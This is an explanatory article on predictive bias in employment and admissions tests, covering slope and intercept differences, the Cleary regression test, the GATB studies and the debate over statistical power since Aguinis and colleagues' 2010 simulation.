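# Is Predictive Bias Rare in Employment Tests? Slope Differences, Intercept Differences and What They Imply for Machine Learning

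## What is predictive bias, and what do slope and intercept differences mean?

Employers and universities often use selection tests to choose among applicants. A selection test is any scored procedure, such as an ability test, a personality questionnaire, or a structured interview in which every candidate answers the same questions and an interviewer marks the answers. Employers use the scores to predict how well applicants will do the job, and colleges use them to predict what grades students will earn. Psychologists call the predicted outcome the criterion. In hiring research it is usually a supervisor's rating of job performance, and in admissions research it is usually first-year college grades.

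A test shows predictive bias when the same score goes with different average levels of performance (the criterion) in different groups. Industrial-organisational psychologists, who study work and hiring, have looked for it since the 1960s, mostly by comparing Black, Hispanic and White test-takers in the United States. By 2010 they had settled on the view that tests are seldom biased and that, when bias does occur, it favours the minority group. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes this view and challenges it. The question now also matters for machine learning, because firms can train models on the same scores and ratings, and a model may learn whatever link between them the data contain.

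### The regression line

Suppose a company tests 200 applicants, hires them all, and rates each one's performance a year later. On a graph, each person is a dot, with the test score X along the bottom and the rating Y up the side. Both are on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. The regression line is the straight line closest to the dots, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them.

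Suppose the line is Y = 0.5X. An applicant who scores 1 has a predicted rating of 0.5, and one who scores 2 has a predicted rating of 1. The slope, 0.5, is how much the predicted rating rises per point of test score. The intercept is the predicted rating at a test score of zero, which here is also zero.

Hardly anyone falls exactly on the line. Some people who score 1 turn out to be excellent and some turn out to be poor, and a test with many such errors is weak but not necessarily biased. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology defines predictive bias in its guidelines, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the American Psychological Association has approved as an official statement. As quoted by Aguinis and Culpepper in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (2023), the definition is "systematic under-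 or overprediction of criterion performance" for people in groups that differ on characteristics irrelevant to that performance. Because the errors must be systematic, there is no predictive bias if the errors for women, or for Hispanic applicants, average out to zero at every score, however large the individual errors are.

Overprediction means that a group performs worse than the regression line predicts from its scores, and underprediction means it performs better. Overprediction therefore helps an applicant, at least at the moment of hiring, and underprediction hurts one. Researchers usually call the majority the reference group and the group compared with it the focal group.

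### The Cleary test

The standard check for predictive bias goes back to Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), a research bulletin on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American college-entrance exam. Cleary called a test biased for or against a group if it led to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for its members, and compared the regression lines of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. The lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges, but they did at the southwestern one, where the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

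The modern Cleary test consists of three equations, each adding one term to the one before. G is 0 for people in the reference group and 1 for people in the focal group, and e is the error left over for each person.

- Model 1, score only: Y = b0 + b1X + e
- Model 2, score and group: Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + e
- Model 3, score, group and their product: Y = b0 + b1X + b2G + b3XG + e

Model 1 has a single line for everybody. Model 2 has two parallel lines, with b2 as the vertical distance between them. The product term in Model 3 allows the slopes to differ too. For a member of the reference group, G is 0, so the last two terms are 0 and the line is b0 + b1X. For a member of the focal group, G is 1, so the line is (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)X. So b2 is the difference in intercepts and b3 is the difference in slopes.

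An analyst fits all three models to the same data and looks at how much each added term improves the fit, measured by the share of the variation in Y that the equation accounts for. Comparing Model 2 with Model 3 tests for a slope difference, and comparing Model 1 with Model 2 tests for an intercept difference. Aguinis and colleagues also describe a preliminary step, in which the analyst compares Model 1 directly with Model 3 to see whether there is any bias before asking which kind. Because an added term always improves the fit a little, if only by chance, the analyst also runs a significance test to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce. Aguinis and Culpepper prefer to choose among the same three models by how well each predicts the performance of people whose data were not used to fit it.

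The slope comparison should come first, because an intercept difference has a plain meaning only when the slopes are equal. Parallel lines stay the same distance apart at every score, but when the slopes differ, the gap changes with the score and b2 is just the gap at a score of zero. Aguinis and Culpepper describe the group coefficient in Model 3 as an average effect across the range of scores. That holds only if the analyst has first shifted the scores so that their overall average is zero.

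### Two focal lines compared

For example, suppose an employer uses the reference line Y = 0.5X to predict everyone's performance, and there are two focal groups. The first group's line is Y = -0.2 + 0.5X, which has the same slope as the reference line but a lower intercept. The second group's line is Y = -0.2 + 0.7X, which has the same lower intercept and a steeper slope.

| Test score | Predicted from the reference line | Actual average, equal slope | Error, equal slope | Actual average, steeper slope | Error, steeper slope |
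|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | -0.5 | -0.7 | overprediction of 0.2 | -0.9 | overprediction of 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | -0.2 | overprediction of 0.2 | -0.2 | overprediction of 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | overprediction of 0.2 | 0.5 | none |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | overprediction of 0.2 | 1.2 | underprediction of 0.2 |

If the slopes are equal, the employer overestimates the average performance of focal applicants by 0.2 at every test score. If the focal group's slope is steeper, the error depends on the score: the employer's prediction is too high for focal applicants who score below 1, correct for those who score 1, and too low for those who score above 1.

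The hiring cutoff determines which of these errors matters. Suppose the job is demanding and the employer requires a predicted rating of at least 0.75, which corresponds to a score of 1.5 on the reference line. Focal applicants, whose line is steeper, reach an expected rating of 0.75 at a score of about 1.36. The employer therefore rejects those who score between 1.36 and 1.5, although on average they would have met the standard. Now suppose the job is easier to fill and a predicted rating of 0 is enough. The cutoff falls to a score of 0, but focal applicants only reach an expected rating of 0 at about 0.29, so those who score between 0 and 0.29 are hired and on average fall short. The same test and pair of lines therefore work against the focal group in the first job and in its favor in the second.

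Averages can hide these errors. Suppose the scores of the focal group, which has the steeper slope, follow a bell curve centered on 0, and the employer hires everyone above 0. The reference line then overpredicts the performance of the hired focal employees by only about 0.04 on average, because it overpredicts those near the cutoff by almost 0.2 and underpredicts those at the top by as much or more, and these errors mostly cancel.

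The sign of the intercept difference can also mislead. In the steeper-slope case the difference is -0.2, which suggests overprediction. If the company had reported scores on a scale whose zero sits at what is now 2, the same data would give a difference of +0.2. Researchers therefore need to find that the slopes are equal, or nearly equal, before they can infer overprediction from an intercept, and much of the argument since 2010 has been about how good the evidence for equal slopes is.

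Employers do not always predict from the reference group's line. Many would fit a single common line to everyone (Model 1), which spreads the errors over both groups. Suppose that, in the earlier example with parallel lines, there are 80 reference employees for every 20 focal ones and both groups have the same average score. The common line then falls 0.16 above the focal line and 0.04 below the reference line, so focal employees are overpredicted by 0.16 instead of 0.2, and reference employees are now underpredicted by 0.04. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional associations, recognise both comparing two groups' slopes and intercepts and looking for systematic departures from a common line.

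### What predictive bias is not

Warne, Yoon and Price counted five meanings of "test bias" in the literature in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"* (2014). Four ideas in particular are confused with predictive bias.

Predictive bias is most often confused with a gap in average scores. Many people reason that if one group scores lower, the test must be biased, but Warne and colleagues report that people with training in psychological testing unanimously reject this inference. They illustrate why with a job-satisfaction questionnaire given to tenured professors and to medical interns, who work 80-hour weeks with nights on call. The professors should score higher, and a questionnaire on which they did not would be suspect. Researchers express such gaps in standard deviations, as the standardised mean difference, or d. A group with a d of 1 below the reference group can lie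 on exactly the same line, Y = 0.5X. Its members then perform 0.5 lower on average, as the line predicts, and face no predictive bias. A gap alone therefore cannot show whether a test is biased, and neither can equal averages. The steeper-slope group above could have the same average score as the reference group and still face predictive bias.

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another. The law firm Ogletree Deakins distinguishes adverse-impact analysis, a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups, from disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful without intent to discriminate. Under the four-fifths rule, the usual American yardstick, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the federal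 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, and Ogletree Deakins reported a projected final action in November 2026 with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review by October 2026. Selection rates could still be compared this way after a repeal. If the two groups on the same line have a d of 1 between them and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff at the reference group's average admits 50 per cent of that group and 16 per cent of the focal group. The ratio is about a third, so a test with no predictive bias can still have severe adverse impact.

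Differential validity is closer to predictive bias and easier to confuse with it. In this literature, validity is the correlation between test scores and the criterion, which reflects how tightly the dots cluster around the line. Differential validity means that this correlation differs between groups, while a slope difference means that one group's line is steeper. Either can occur without the other, because dots can lie close to a shallow line or scatter widely around a steep one. Even specialists blur the terms, as when Warne and colleagues discuss differing regression lines under the heading "differential predictive validity".

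Aguinis and colleagues, following the professional guidelines, distinguish bias from unfairness. They treat fairness as a social concept with at least four competing definitions, and bias as a psychometric concept with a definition precise enough for courts to have adopted it. The distinction is useful, but nobody keeps to it perfectly. Aguinis and Culpepper hold that selection decisions made in the presence of predictive bias violate principles of equal treatment and equal opportunity, which is a moral claim based on a statistical one. Warne and colleagues explain that most testing experts worry little about parallel regression lines when the focal group has the lower intercept, because a common line then gives disadvantaged applicants higher predictions than their own group's line would. That is a judgement about whom an error may harm. Someone who thinks every applicant has a claim to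 an accurate prediction would not share it, and Aguinis and colleagues point out that American employment law protects majority applicants as well.

Finding predictive bias, in the technical sense, also doesn't show what caused it. Warne and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Black students graduate from college at lower rates than White students with the same SAT score. The reason may be money troubles or a hostile campus rather than a flaw in the exam. Because regression lines depend on both scores and outcomes, a difference between groups' lines neither establishes nor rules out measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group.

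### Reliability, range restriction and power

Studies estimate the regression lines from imperfect measures of a limited set of people, and three properties of the data affect the results.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. A person who retook the same test next week would score slightly differently because of sleep, lucky guesses or the particular questions. A reliability of 0.8 means that this noise makes up a fifth of the variance. In one calculation, Aguinis and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.90 for a battery of ability tests and 0.52 for supervisors' ratings, so nearly half of the variance in the ratings would be noise. Noise in the criterion, here the ratings, scatters the dots up and down without tilting the regression line, but noise in the test flattens the line. If the test's reliability is 0.8, a true slope of 0.5 becomes an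 observed slope of 0.4.

Range restriction is the narrowing of score variation that occurs when a study covers only people already selected. The company in our example hired all 200 applicants, but a real company has performance ratings only for the people it hired. If scores followed a bell curve and the company hired the top half, the standard deviation of scores among employees would be about 0.6 of that among applicants. With the line Y = 0.5X, the correlation would drop from 0.5 among applicants to about 0.33 among employees. The slope would stay at 0.5 as long as the company hired on this test alone and the relationship is a straight line, but the analyst's estimate of it would be less precise because the scores cover a narrower range.

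Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. Suppose the steeper-slope group has a true slope of 0.7 and the other group 0.5, both groups have the same spread of test scores, and ratings scatter around both lines as widely as a correlation of 0.5 implies for the reference group. A study of 100 employees, 20 of them from the focal group, would find a significant slope difference (at the usual 5 per cent threshold) only about 15 per cent of the time. To reach 80 per cent, it would need roughly 920 employees in the same proportions, or about 590 if the groups were of equal size. If the company had hired only the top half of each group, the study would need about 2,500 employees instead of 920. Unreliable tests and ratings would raise the number further.

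## Why did industrial-organisational psychologists conclude that predictive bias is rare?

Psychologists compared groups' test scores for decades before anyone compared regression lines. In *Individual Differences and Their Measurement*, a review of a century of research in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Sackett, Lievens and Kuncel note that the journal's first volume, in 1917, included work on bias and group differences. Researchers did this early work out of curiosity about a new technology, the group intelligence test, and not because of civil rights law. Several of them doubted that a gap in average scores meant much when the groups also differed in language, age, social class or schooling. Cleary's definition of bias in the 1960s narrowed the question to whether, among people with the same score, one group does better afterwards.

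### The first college studies

Cleary's evidence was reassuring but came from only three colleges. The regression lines differed at one of them, and there Cleary judged the SAT only "slightly biased", in Black students' favour. The 1968 journal version of the study nonetheless became the standard citation for the method.

Temp (1971), in *Validity of the SAT for Blacks and Whites in Thirteen Integrated Institutions*, covered more institutions. (Aguinis and Culpepper mistakenly credit this study to Pfeifer and Sedlacek, who also published on the question in 1971.) Temp worried that an equation suited to White students would underpredict the grades of Black students, but Black students as a group earned grades about as good as the equation predicted, or worse. At many of the institutions, however, no single equation fitted both groups, which is predictive bias by Cleary's definition. Temp declined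 to generalise and urged admissions officers to run their own studies.

So by 1971 the findings were fairly consistent about the direction of the error, but not about whether there was any error. Finding that one equation does not fit both groups also does not show whether their slopes or their intercepts differ.

Job studies had a different problem. Researchers often compared a test's correlation with performance in each group, but Bartlett, Bobko and colleagues (1978), in *Testing for Fairness with a Moderated Multiple Regression Strategy*, argued that this could not settle whether the test was fair. Employers use a regression line to turn a score into a prediction, so analysts should compare each group's regression line. Their "moderated multiple regression" is the Cleary test under another name.

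### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The largest body of evidence on jobs came from the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of ability tests that the US Employment Service wanted to use widely in referring job seekers to employers. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee to assess the plan. The committee's 1989 report includes a chapter on group differences, *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*.

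The committee used 72 studies, each of a single job, with at least 50 Black workers and 50 "nonminority" workers, a category that also excluded Hispanic, Asian and Native American workers. The studies included 6,290 Black and 11,923 nonminority workers in total, an average of about 87 and 166 per study. The criterion was nearly always a supervisor's rating, and the supervisors knew the ratings were for research only.

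The slopes differed significantly in 2 of the 72 studies. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four such results even if every pair of true slopes were equal, so this count gave no evidence of slope differences. Because a single study of this size has little power to detect a slope difference, the committee also looked at the t-ratios from all 72 studies together. The t-ratio is the nonminority slope minus the minority slope, divided by the standard error of that difference (a measure of how far chance would typically move it). If the true slopes were equal, there would be about as many positive ratios as negative ones, with an average near zero. The nonminority slope was steeper in 47 studies and shallower in 25, and the average ratio was 0.30, significantly above zero. The committee concluded that the slope tends to be greater for nonminority workers, by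 an amount usually too small to detect reliably in a single study.

"Slope differences are rarely found" fairly describes the 2 in 72 but not the 47 to 25.

Intercept differences were more common. Of the 70 studies without a significant slope difference, 26 had a significant intercept difference, and the nonminority line was higher in 25 of those. The median gap across all 72 studies was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation of the ratings. The committee then examined what would happen if an employer used one line for everybody. In the median study, the common line was too high by 0.13 standard deviations for a Black worker with the average score of Black workers in the study. It was too high by 0.18 for one who scored a standard deviation above that average, and by 0.05 for one who scored a standard deviation below it. In 11 of the 72 studies the common line was too low at the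 average score, though much of the variation between studies was probably sampling error.

A test with low validity can overpredict the performance of a group that scores lower on it, as rough arithmetic with the committee's figures shows. Black test-takers typically scored about one standard deviation below White test-takers on the GATB. The test's validity was only 0.19 for nonminority workers, so it predicts a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations in performance ratings. A review by Ford and colleagues, which the committee relied on, put the correlation between race and rated performance at 0.20, which is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations if the groups are equal in size. The gap in ratings is therefore much smaller than the gap in scores, but about twice as large as the test predicts. The difference of roughly 0.2 between the actual and predicted gaps is close to the intercept difference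 that the committee observed. A more valid test with the same score gap would have overpredicted less.

All of this assumes that the ratings are sound, and the committee was uneasy about them. If supervisors underrate Black workers, an unbiased test will appear to overpredict their performance. An earlier review by Kraiger and Ford covered 74 studies, 14 of which included Black raters. White raters put the average White worker above 64 per cent of Black workers, and Black raters put the average Black worker above 67 per cent of White workers. However, Ford and colleagues found 53 studies that had both ratings and an objective measure, such as absences, units produced or customer complaints. The correlation with race was 0.21 for the objective measures and 0.20 for the ratings, so rater bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap in ratings. The committee still listed possible rater bias as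 a reason to qualify its conclusion.

Ten years later Rotundo and Sackett (1999) went back to the Employment Service's data for 1972 to 1987. They compared 17,020 White workers with 1,212 Black workers, then the same number of White workers with 6,296 Black workers, and found no evidence of a slope difference in either comparison. Using the correlations and standard deviations that Aguinis and colleagues report, one can calculate that the predicted rating rises by about 0.16 per point of test score for White workers and 0.12 for Black workers in the first comparison, and by 0.16 for both in the second. Rotundo and Sackett suspected that their power to detect a small difference was "reasonably high", but Aguinis and colleagues later put it at 10 per cent for the first comparison and 5 per cent for the second.

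These samples were very large for the field. But the 1989 and 1999 analyses both used the same agency's validation studies, with the same test battery and supervisors' ratings as the criterion, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

### From finding to doctrine

Psychologists had settled on this conclusion before the GATB analyses were done. Another National Research Council committee wrote in 1982 that a single equation gives Black test-takers predictions similar to, or somewhat higher than, those from an equation based on their own group's data, and the 1989 committee quoted this with approval. In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter, reviewing 85 years of research on hiring, wrote that "the usual finding has been a lack of predictive bias for minorities and women". The 2003 edition of the SIOP *Principles* stated that for comparisons of White with African American and Hispanic test-takers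 "slope differences are rarely found", that intercept differences are "not uncommon", and that these typically lead to overprediction of minority performance.

Practitioners largely agreed. Murphy, Cronin and Tam (2003), in *Controversy and consensus regarding the use of cognitive ability testing in organizations*, surveyed 703 SIOP members on 49 propositions and found a consensus that cognitive ability tests are valid and fair. Respondents were split on whether cognitive ability has a unique status among predictors. Textbooks repeated the point about fairness. Cascio and Aguinis wrote in their 2005 textbook that "differences most frequently occur (if at all) in intercepts", though Herman Aguinis led the challenge to that view five years later. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*,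 lists predictive bias among five "persistent beliefs" about ability tests, alongside the belief that scores stop mattering above some threshold.

The fifth edition of the *Principles*, published by SIOP in 2018, keeps the rule that slope differences, intercept differences or both indicate predictive bias. Its reference list includes both the 2010 paper by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce and the main replies to it.

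Researchers also reached much the same conclusion when they looked beyond ability tests and American ethnic groups. Aguinis and colleagues list studies of personality measures, safety suitability tests, and groups that differ in socioeconomic status. In the Netherlands, te Nijenhuis and van der Flier compared native Dutch test-takers with people of Turkish, North African, Surinamese, Antillean and Yugoslav origin. In Israel, Reeb compared people born in the country with immigrants from the Middle East, North Africa and Europe. In South Africa, Rushton, Skuy and Bons compared Black with non-Black Africans.

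That breadth makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to American society or to one test. It does much less to rule out a fault in the method, since a Cleary test with too few people is as likely to miss slope differences in Israel as in the United States. The pattern also does not hold for every group. Women do better in college than their admission scores would predict, which is underprediction, and the reference list of the 2018 *Principles* includes a paper by Keiser and colleagues on why.

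### Three claims, not one

The traditional position comes to three separate claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Slopes seldom differ between groups.
2. Intercepts sometimes differ.
3. When intercepts differ, a common line usually overpredicts the performance of the minority group.

The claim about slopes is the hardest to establish because it says that something is absent. It depends on studies that were able to detect a slope difference, and the 1989 committee's pooled comparison already suggested small differences. The claim that intercepts sometimes differ is easy to check and held up well in the GATB data. The claim about overprediction also held up well, with 25 of 26 significant differences in the same direction, but it depends on the intercept differences being real and not a result of imperfect measurement. It also has to hold for groups other than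 Black Americans, and later studies of Hispanic workers have had conflicting results.

These findings do not show that predictive bias is rare, though people often summarise them that way. SIOP counts an intercept difference in either direction as predictive bias. If 26 of 70 jobs have one large enough to detect in samples averaging about 250 people, then predictive bias in the GATB was common. A significant intercept difference *against* Black workers was rare, appearing in one study out of 70. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 sentence is defensible only if "bias" means underprediction. In 1974 they had written that, if one accepts individual merit as the principle, it appears "unfair to overpredict or underpredict the performance of any individual or group".

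The error could still harm minorities, for example if overprediction on average concealed underprediction among the high scorers, who are the people employers hire. The GATB data give little support to that worry, at least for Black workers, because the overprediction grew with the score.

But a test can overpredict a group's performance and still exclude most of the group for very little benefit. The weighted average validity for Black workers in the 72 studies was 0.12, and in a quarter of the studies it was 0.03 or less. At 0.12, workers who score in the top half get ratings that average only about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those of workers in the bottom half. The committee concluded that using the GATB to select Black applicants without regard to race would bring very modest gains in performance and substantial adverse impact. A Cleary test would not detect the small gains or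 the adverse impact.

### Who defends the position now

The position still has serious defenders. Dahlke and Sackett (2022), in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*, examined selection procedures that combine several scores, the kind most colleges and many employers use. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, who disagree with them, Dahlke and Sackett concluded that predictive bias is small and consists of overprediction for underrepresented groups. Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023) reached a similar conclusion about Hispanic workers from 119 GATB studies, with the caveat that the answer depends on how one corrects for imperfections in the data.

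The broadest recent defence of the tests themselves is *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which affirms the evidence for continuing to use them in both hiring and admissions. A year earlier, the same journal published *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection* (Woods and Patterson, 2024), which proposes that employers immediately give the scores less weight when choosing graduates and higher professionals, and eventually stop using them. The proposal relies on recent evidence that the tests predict performance less well than psychologists had believed. This argument concerns validity, so someone could accept it in full and still hold that the regression lines are the same for every group.

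The defenders also disagree among themselves about the statistics. Sackett's group did not correct the Hispanic-White score gap for range restriction, because most of the GATB studies tested people already in the job. In-Sue Oh, who co-wrote the 2025 defence, had argued against this decision in 2023. Oh and colleagues found it hard to accept that such workers show no range restriction unless their employers had hired them at random.

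## Could real slope differences have gone undetected?

Aguinis and colleagues argued in 2010 that most of the studies cited as evidence that slopes rarely differ had very little chance of detecting a difference.

Their first piece of evidence was the small samples in validation studies, in which researchers check whether test scores predict performance in a particular job. Most of what psychologists know about hiring tests comes from these studies. Aguinis and colleagues cited four reviews of published validation studies. The oldest covered 406 studies from 1954 to 1969 and found a median sample of 68 people. The one with the most recent studies covered 86 from 1983 to 1994 and found a median of 113. As they acknowledge, these reviews cover validation research in general. Studies of predictive bias can be larger, and those in the GATB analysis averaged about 250 people.

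The split between the groups matters as well as the total number of employees, because the less precise of the two slopes limits the precision of the comparison. A study of 80 reference and 20 focal employees compares slopes about as precisely as a study with 32 in each group. Range restriction makes this worse when the focal group scores lower. If one applicant in five belongs to the focal group, its average score is three-quarters of a standard deviation lower, and the employer hires the top 40 per cent of all scorers, only about one employee in ten will come from the focal group, and those employees' scores will be bunched just above the cutoff.

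### The 2010 simulation

To find out how much these problems matter together, Aguinis and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They generated artificial test-takers from regression lines with known differences, applied the Cleary test to each sample, and counted how often it detected the difference. They varied the size of the true difference, the sample size, the focal group's share of the sample, the gap in average scores, the reliability of the test and of the ratings, and the amount of range restriction. They drew 5,000 samples for each of the 3,185,000 combinations of conditions. The validity of the test was 0.50 throughout.

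They measured the true slope difference by how much of the variance in performance it explains, which is hard to picture. The equation they used to generate performance can convert this measure into slopes. The table gives these slopes for a focal group that makes up 20 per cent of the people, alongside the power they found under conditions typical of ability tests.

| Variance explained by the slope difference | Slopes, reference and focal | Average power | Power with 100 people | Power with 1,000 people |
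|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55 and 0.30 | 14% | 5–8% | 13–33% |
| 2% | 0.57 and 0.22 | 23% | 7–11% | 23–58% |
| 3% | 0.59 and 0.15 | 31% | 7–13% | 31–76% |
| 4% | 0.60 and 0.10 | 39% | 8–17% | 41–87% |

The averages cover studies of 100, 500 and 1,000 people, so they are generous to a literature in which 100 is normal. Of the 192 combinations behind the table, only three reached the usual target of 80 per cent power, all with 1,000 people and a 4 per cent effect. (The test for an intercept difference did far better, with average power of 74 per cent for a 1 per cent effect, although some of its detections are artefacts.)

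Measurement error and range restriction account for much of the loss of power. With perfectly reliable measures and no range restriction, a study of 1,000 people, 200 of them from the focal group, would detect the 1 per cent difference about 94 per cent of the time. When the test and the ratings each had a reliability of 0.85 and only the top 40 per cent of scorers were left in the data, power in the simulation fell to 14 per cent. Across the whole simulation, power depended most on the size of the true difference and the number of people in the study, and least on reliability.

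The argument that small studies miss real slope differences is right. If the two groups' slopes in a job were 0.55 and 0.30, a validation study of 100 people would almost always miss the difference. A psychologist who counted the significant results in fifty such studies would conclude that slopes hardly ever differ.

But the effects in the table are not small. With slopes of 0.60 and 0.10, a test predicts well for one group and is nearly useless for the other. Even at the 1 per cent effect, each point on the test raises predicted performance almost twice as much for a reference applicant as for a focal one. The simulation shows how often the Cleary test would miss differences of this size if they existed, but it cannot show that they exist, because Aguinis and colleagues built them into the data. They acknowledge this, writing that "we do not know for certain that it does" and that their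 simulated data concern what could be happening, not what is happening.

The GATB studies allow a rough check. The National Research Council's committee analysed 72 of them, and in one of average size, chance typically moves the estimated slope difference by about 0.13 standard deviations of the rating per standard deviation of test score. If the true slopes had differed by 0.2 among the workers studied, about a third of the studies, or some two dozen, should have shown a significant difference, but the committee found two. Low power cannot explain a shortfall that large, so differences as big as those in the simulation were not common in these jobs.

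The same arithmetic suggests that a much smaller difference did go undetected. The committee's average t-ratio of 0.30, multiplied by 0.13, implies that the nonminority slope was steeper by about 0.04. A single study of that size would have about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.04, barely higher than its chance of a false positive if the slopes were equal.

### Reasons to expect a difference

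Low power means only that studies could have missed slope differences, so Aguinis and colleagues also gave reasons to expect them. One is the anthropologist John Ogbu's argument that minorities with a long history of exclusion may see tests as part of the majority's culture and doubt that a good score will be rewarded. Another is stereotype threat, the finding that people do worse on a test when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype of their group.

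Neither reason leads directly to a difference in slopes. If stereotype threat lowered every Black applicant's score by the same five points, the line would shift sideways without changing slope. The slope would flatten only if the threat affected some people much more than others, making scores a less reliable measure of ability, or if the ratio of its effect on test scores to its effect on job performance differed between strong and weak applicants. Either could happen, but it would take a study to show that it does.

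Range restriction might mask a slope difference, as one study illustrates. In *Differential Prediction of FAA Academy Performance on the Basis of Race*, Broach, Farmer and Young (1999) compared 282 Black and 8,542 White trainees who had taken the aptitude test for air traffic controllers. They found no slope difference in the uncorrected data, but a significant one after correcting for range restriction. The correction estimates what the statistics would have been among all applicants, so the second result depends on assumptions about people the academy never taught.

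### Did the largest study lack power?

The study with the largest samples is the hardest to explain by low statistical power. In *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, Rotundo and Sackett (1999) tested whether biased ratings by White supervisors had concealed predictive bias. They compared Black and White employees when White supervisors had rated everyone, and again when a supervisor of the same race had rated each employee. They found no predictive bias against Black employees in either case.

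Aguinis and colleagues estimated that the study's power was 10.1 per cent in the comparison with 1,212 Black workers. They calculated that raising it to 80 per cent would have required 32,000 Black and 90,000 White workers, as well as ratings with a reliability of 0.90 instead of 0.52. For the comparison with 6,296 Black workers, they estimated power at 5.1 per cent and calculated that even 50,000 Black and 120,000 White workers with the more reliable ratings would have left it below 10 per cent.

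If a study would still have almost no power with 170,000 people, its size is probably not the reason. Power depends on the size of the difference to be detected, and Aguinis and colleagues used the differences that Rotundo and Sackett had observed. The test's correlation with ratings was 0.15 for White workers, and 0.10 and 0.14 for the two groups of Black workers. Power calculated this way mostly restates the result. A result that just reaches significance always has a calculated power of about 50 per cent, so a nonsignificant result has less, however good the study was. In the comparison with 6,296 Black workers, the two slopes were almost identical, and the calculated power of 5.1 per cent is almost exactly the false-alarm rate expected if the slopes were equal.

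The calculation also seems to count measurement error twice. The formula in their appendix starts with the correlation between error-free scores and ratings, then reduces it to account for unreliability. But the correlations they entered came from real scores and ratings, so measurement error had already lowered them. Without the second reduction, power in the comparison with 1,212 Black workers is about 16 per cent. That is still low, but the difference matters when the original figure is used as evidence about this particular study.

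One can estimate how large a slope difference Rotundo and Sackett could have detected from the published correlations and standard deviations, treating the workers as one simple sample. The White slope was about 0.16. With 1,212 Black workers, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Black slope of 0.06 or lower, so it provides only weak evidence against smaller differences. With 6,296 Black workers, it had the same chance of detecting a slope of 0.11 or lower, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the Black slope runs from about 0.13 to 0.19. A difference that explained 1 per cent of the variance in ratings, the smallest in the table above, would have required a negative slope for Black workers, which the study would have detected.

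Rotundo and Sackett suspected that their statistical power was "reasonably high", which is true for the larger comparison but doubtful for the smaller one. They ruled out only a large slope difference in these jobs, on a test that predicted ratings weakly for everyone.

### Do small differences cause many wrong decisions?

Aguinis and colleagues respond to the complaint that the differences were tiny by arguing that even a small difference between regression lines can lead an employer that hires thousands of people to make many wrong decisions, each of which matters to the person affected. They counted these decisions using a method from Aguinis and Smith (2007), *Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors*.

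As in the earlier example of a demanding job, the employer turns the performance it requires into one cutoff for everyone, this time from the common line:

cutoff = (required performance − intercept) ÷ slope

The analyst then calculates each group's cutoff from its own intercept and slope. If a group's cutoff is lower than the one used for hiring, its members who score between the two are false negatives (wrongly rejected). If it is higher, they are false positives (wrongly hired). Aguinis and Smith call these bias-based errors, to distinguish them from the mistakes that any imperfect test produces.

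Aguinis and colleagues applied this to Rotundo and Sackett's data with a required rating of 0, which is close to the average. In the comparison with 1,212 Black workers, they found that the common line would wrongly reject about 250 of them (20.6 per cent) and wrongly accept about 242 White workers.

The first difficulty is that the count includes errors that slope differences didn't cause. The method compares whole lines, so it also picks up differences in their height. In the comparison with 6,296 Black workers, the slopes were practically the same, yet the method gave even more errors, and in the other direction: about 1,134 Black workers wrongly hired and 2,451 White workers wrongly rejected. Those errors come almost entirely from the difference in height, and they favour Black applicants, as the traditional position would predict.

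The formula also divides by the slope, so when a line is nearly flat, a tiny vertical gap becomes a wide band of test scores with many people in it. Black workers in this comparison had an average rating of 0.03 and a slope of about 0.12, so their own line reaches a rating of 0 at a score 0.29 standard deviations below their average. For the common line to reject a further 20.6 per cent of them, its cutoff must be about 0.23 standard deviations above their average, where their own line predicts a rating of roughly 0.05. The 250 wrongly rejected workers therefore had predicted ratings between 0 and roughly 0.05, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1. Their chance of meeting the standard was between 50 and 52 per cent, so rejecting them was an error by definition, but only slightly less accurate than tossing a coin.

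The estimates are also too noisy to support the count. The average rating of the 1,212 people has a standard error of about 0.03, as large as the average itself. If the common cutoff stays the same and the Black workers' true average rating is 0, the number wrongly rejected falls from 250 to about 110. If the true average is 0.06, the number rises to about 380. If the true average is two standard errors below the estimate, nobody is wrongly rejected and a few are wrongly hired. Aguinis and Smith had advised analysts with small samples to repeat the calculation across each estimate's confidence interval. Aguinis and colleagues gave a single figure, probably because they regarded a sample of 18,000 as large.

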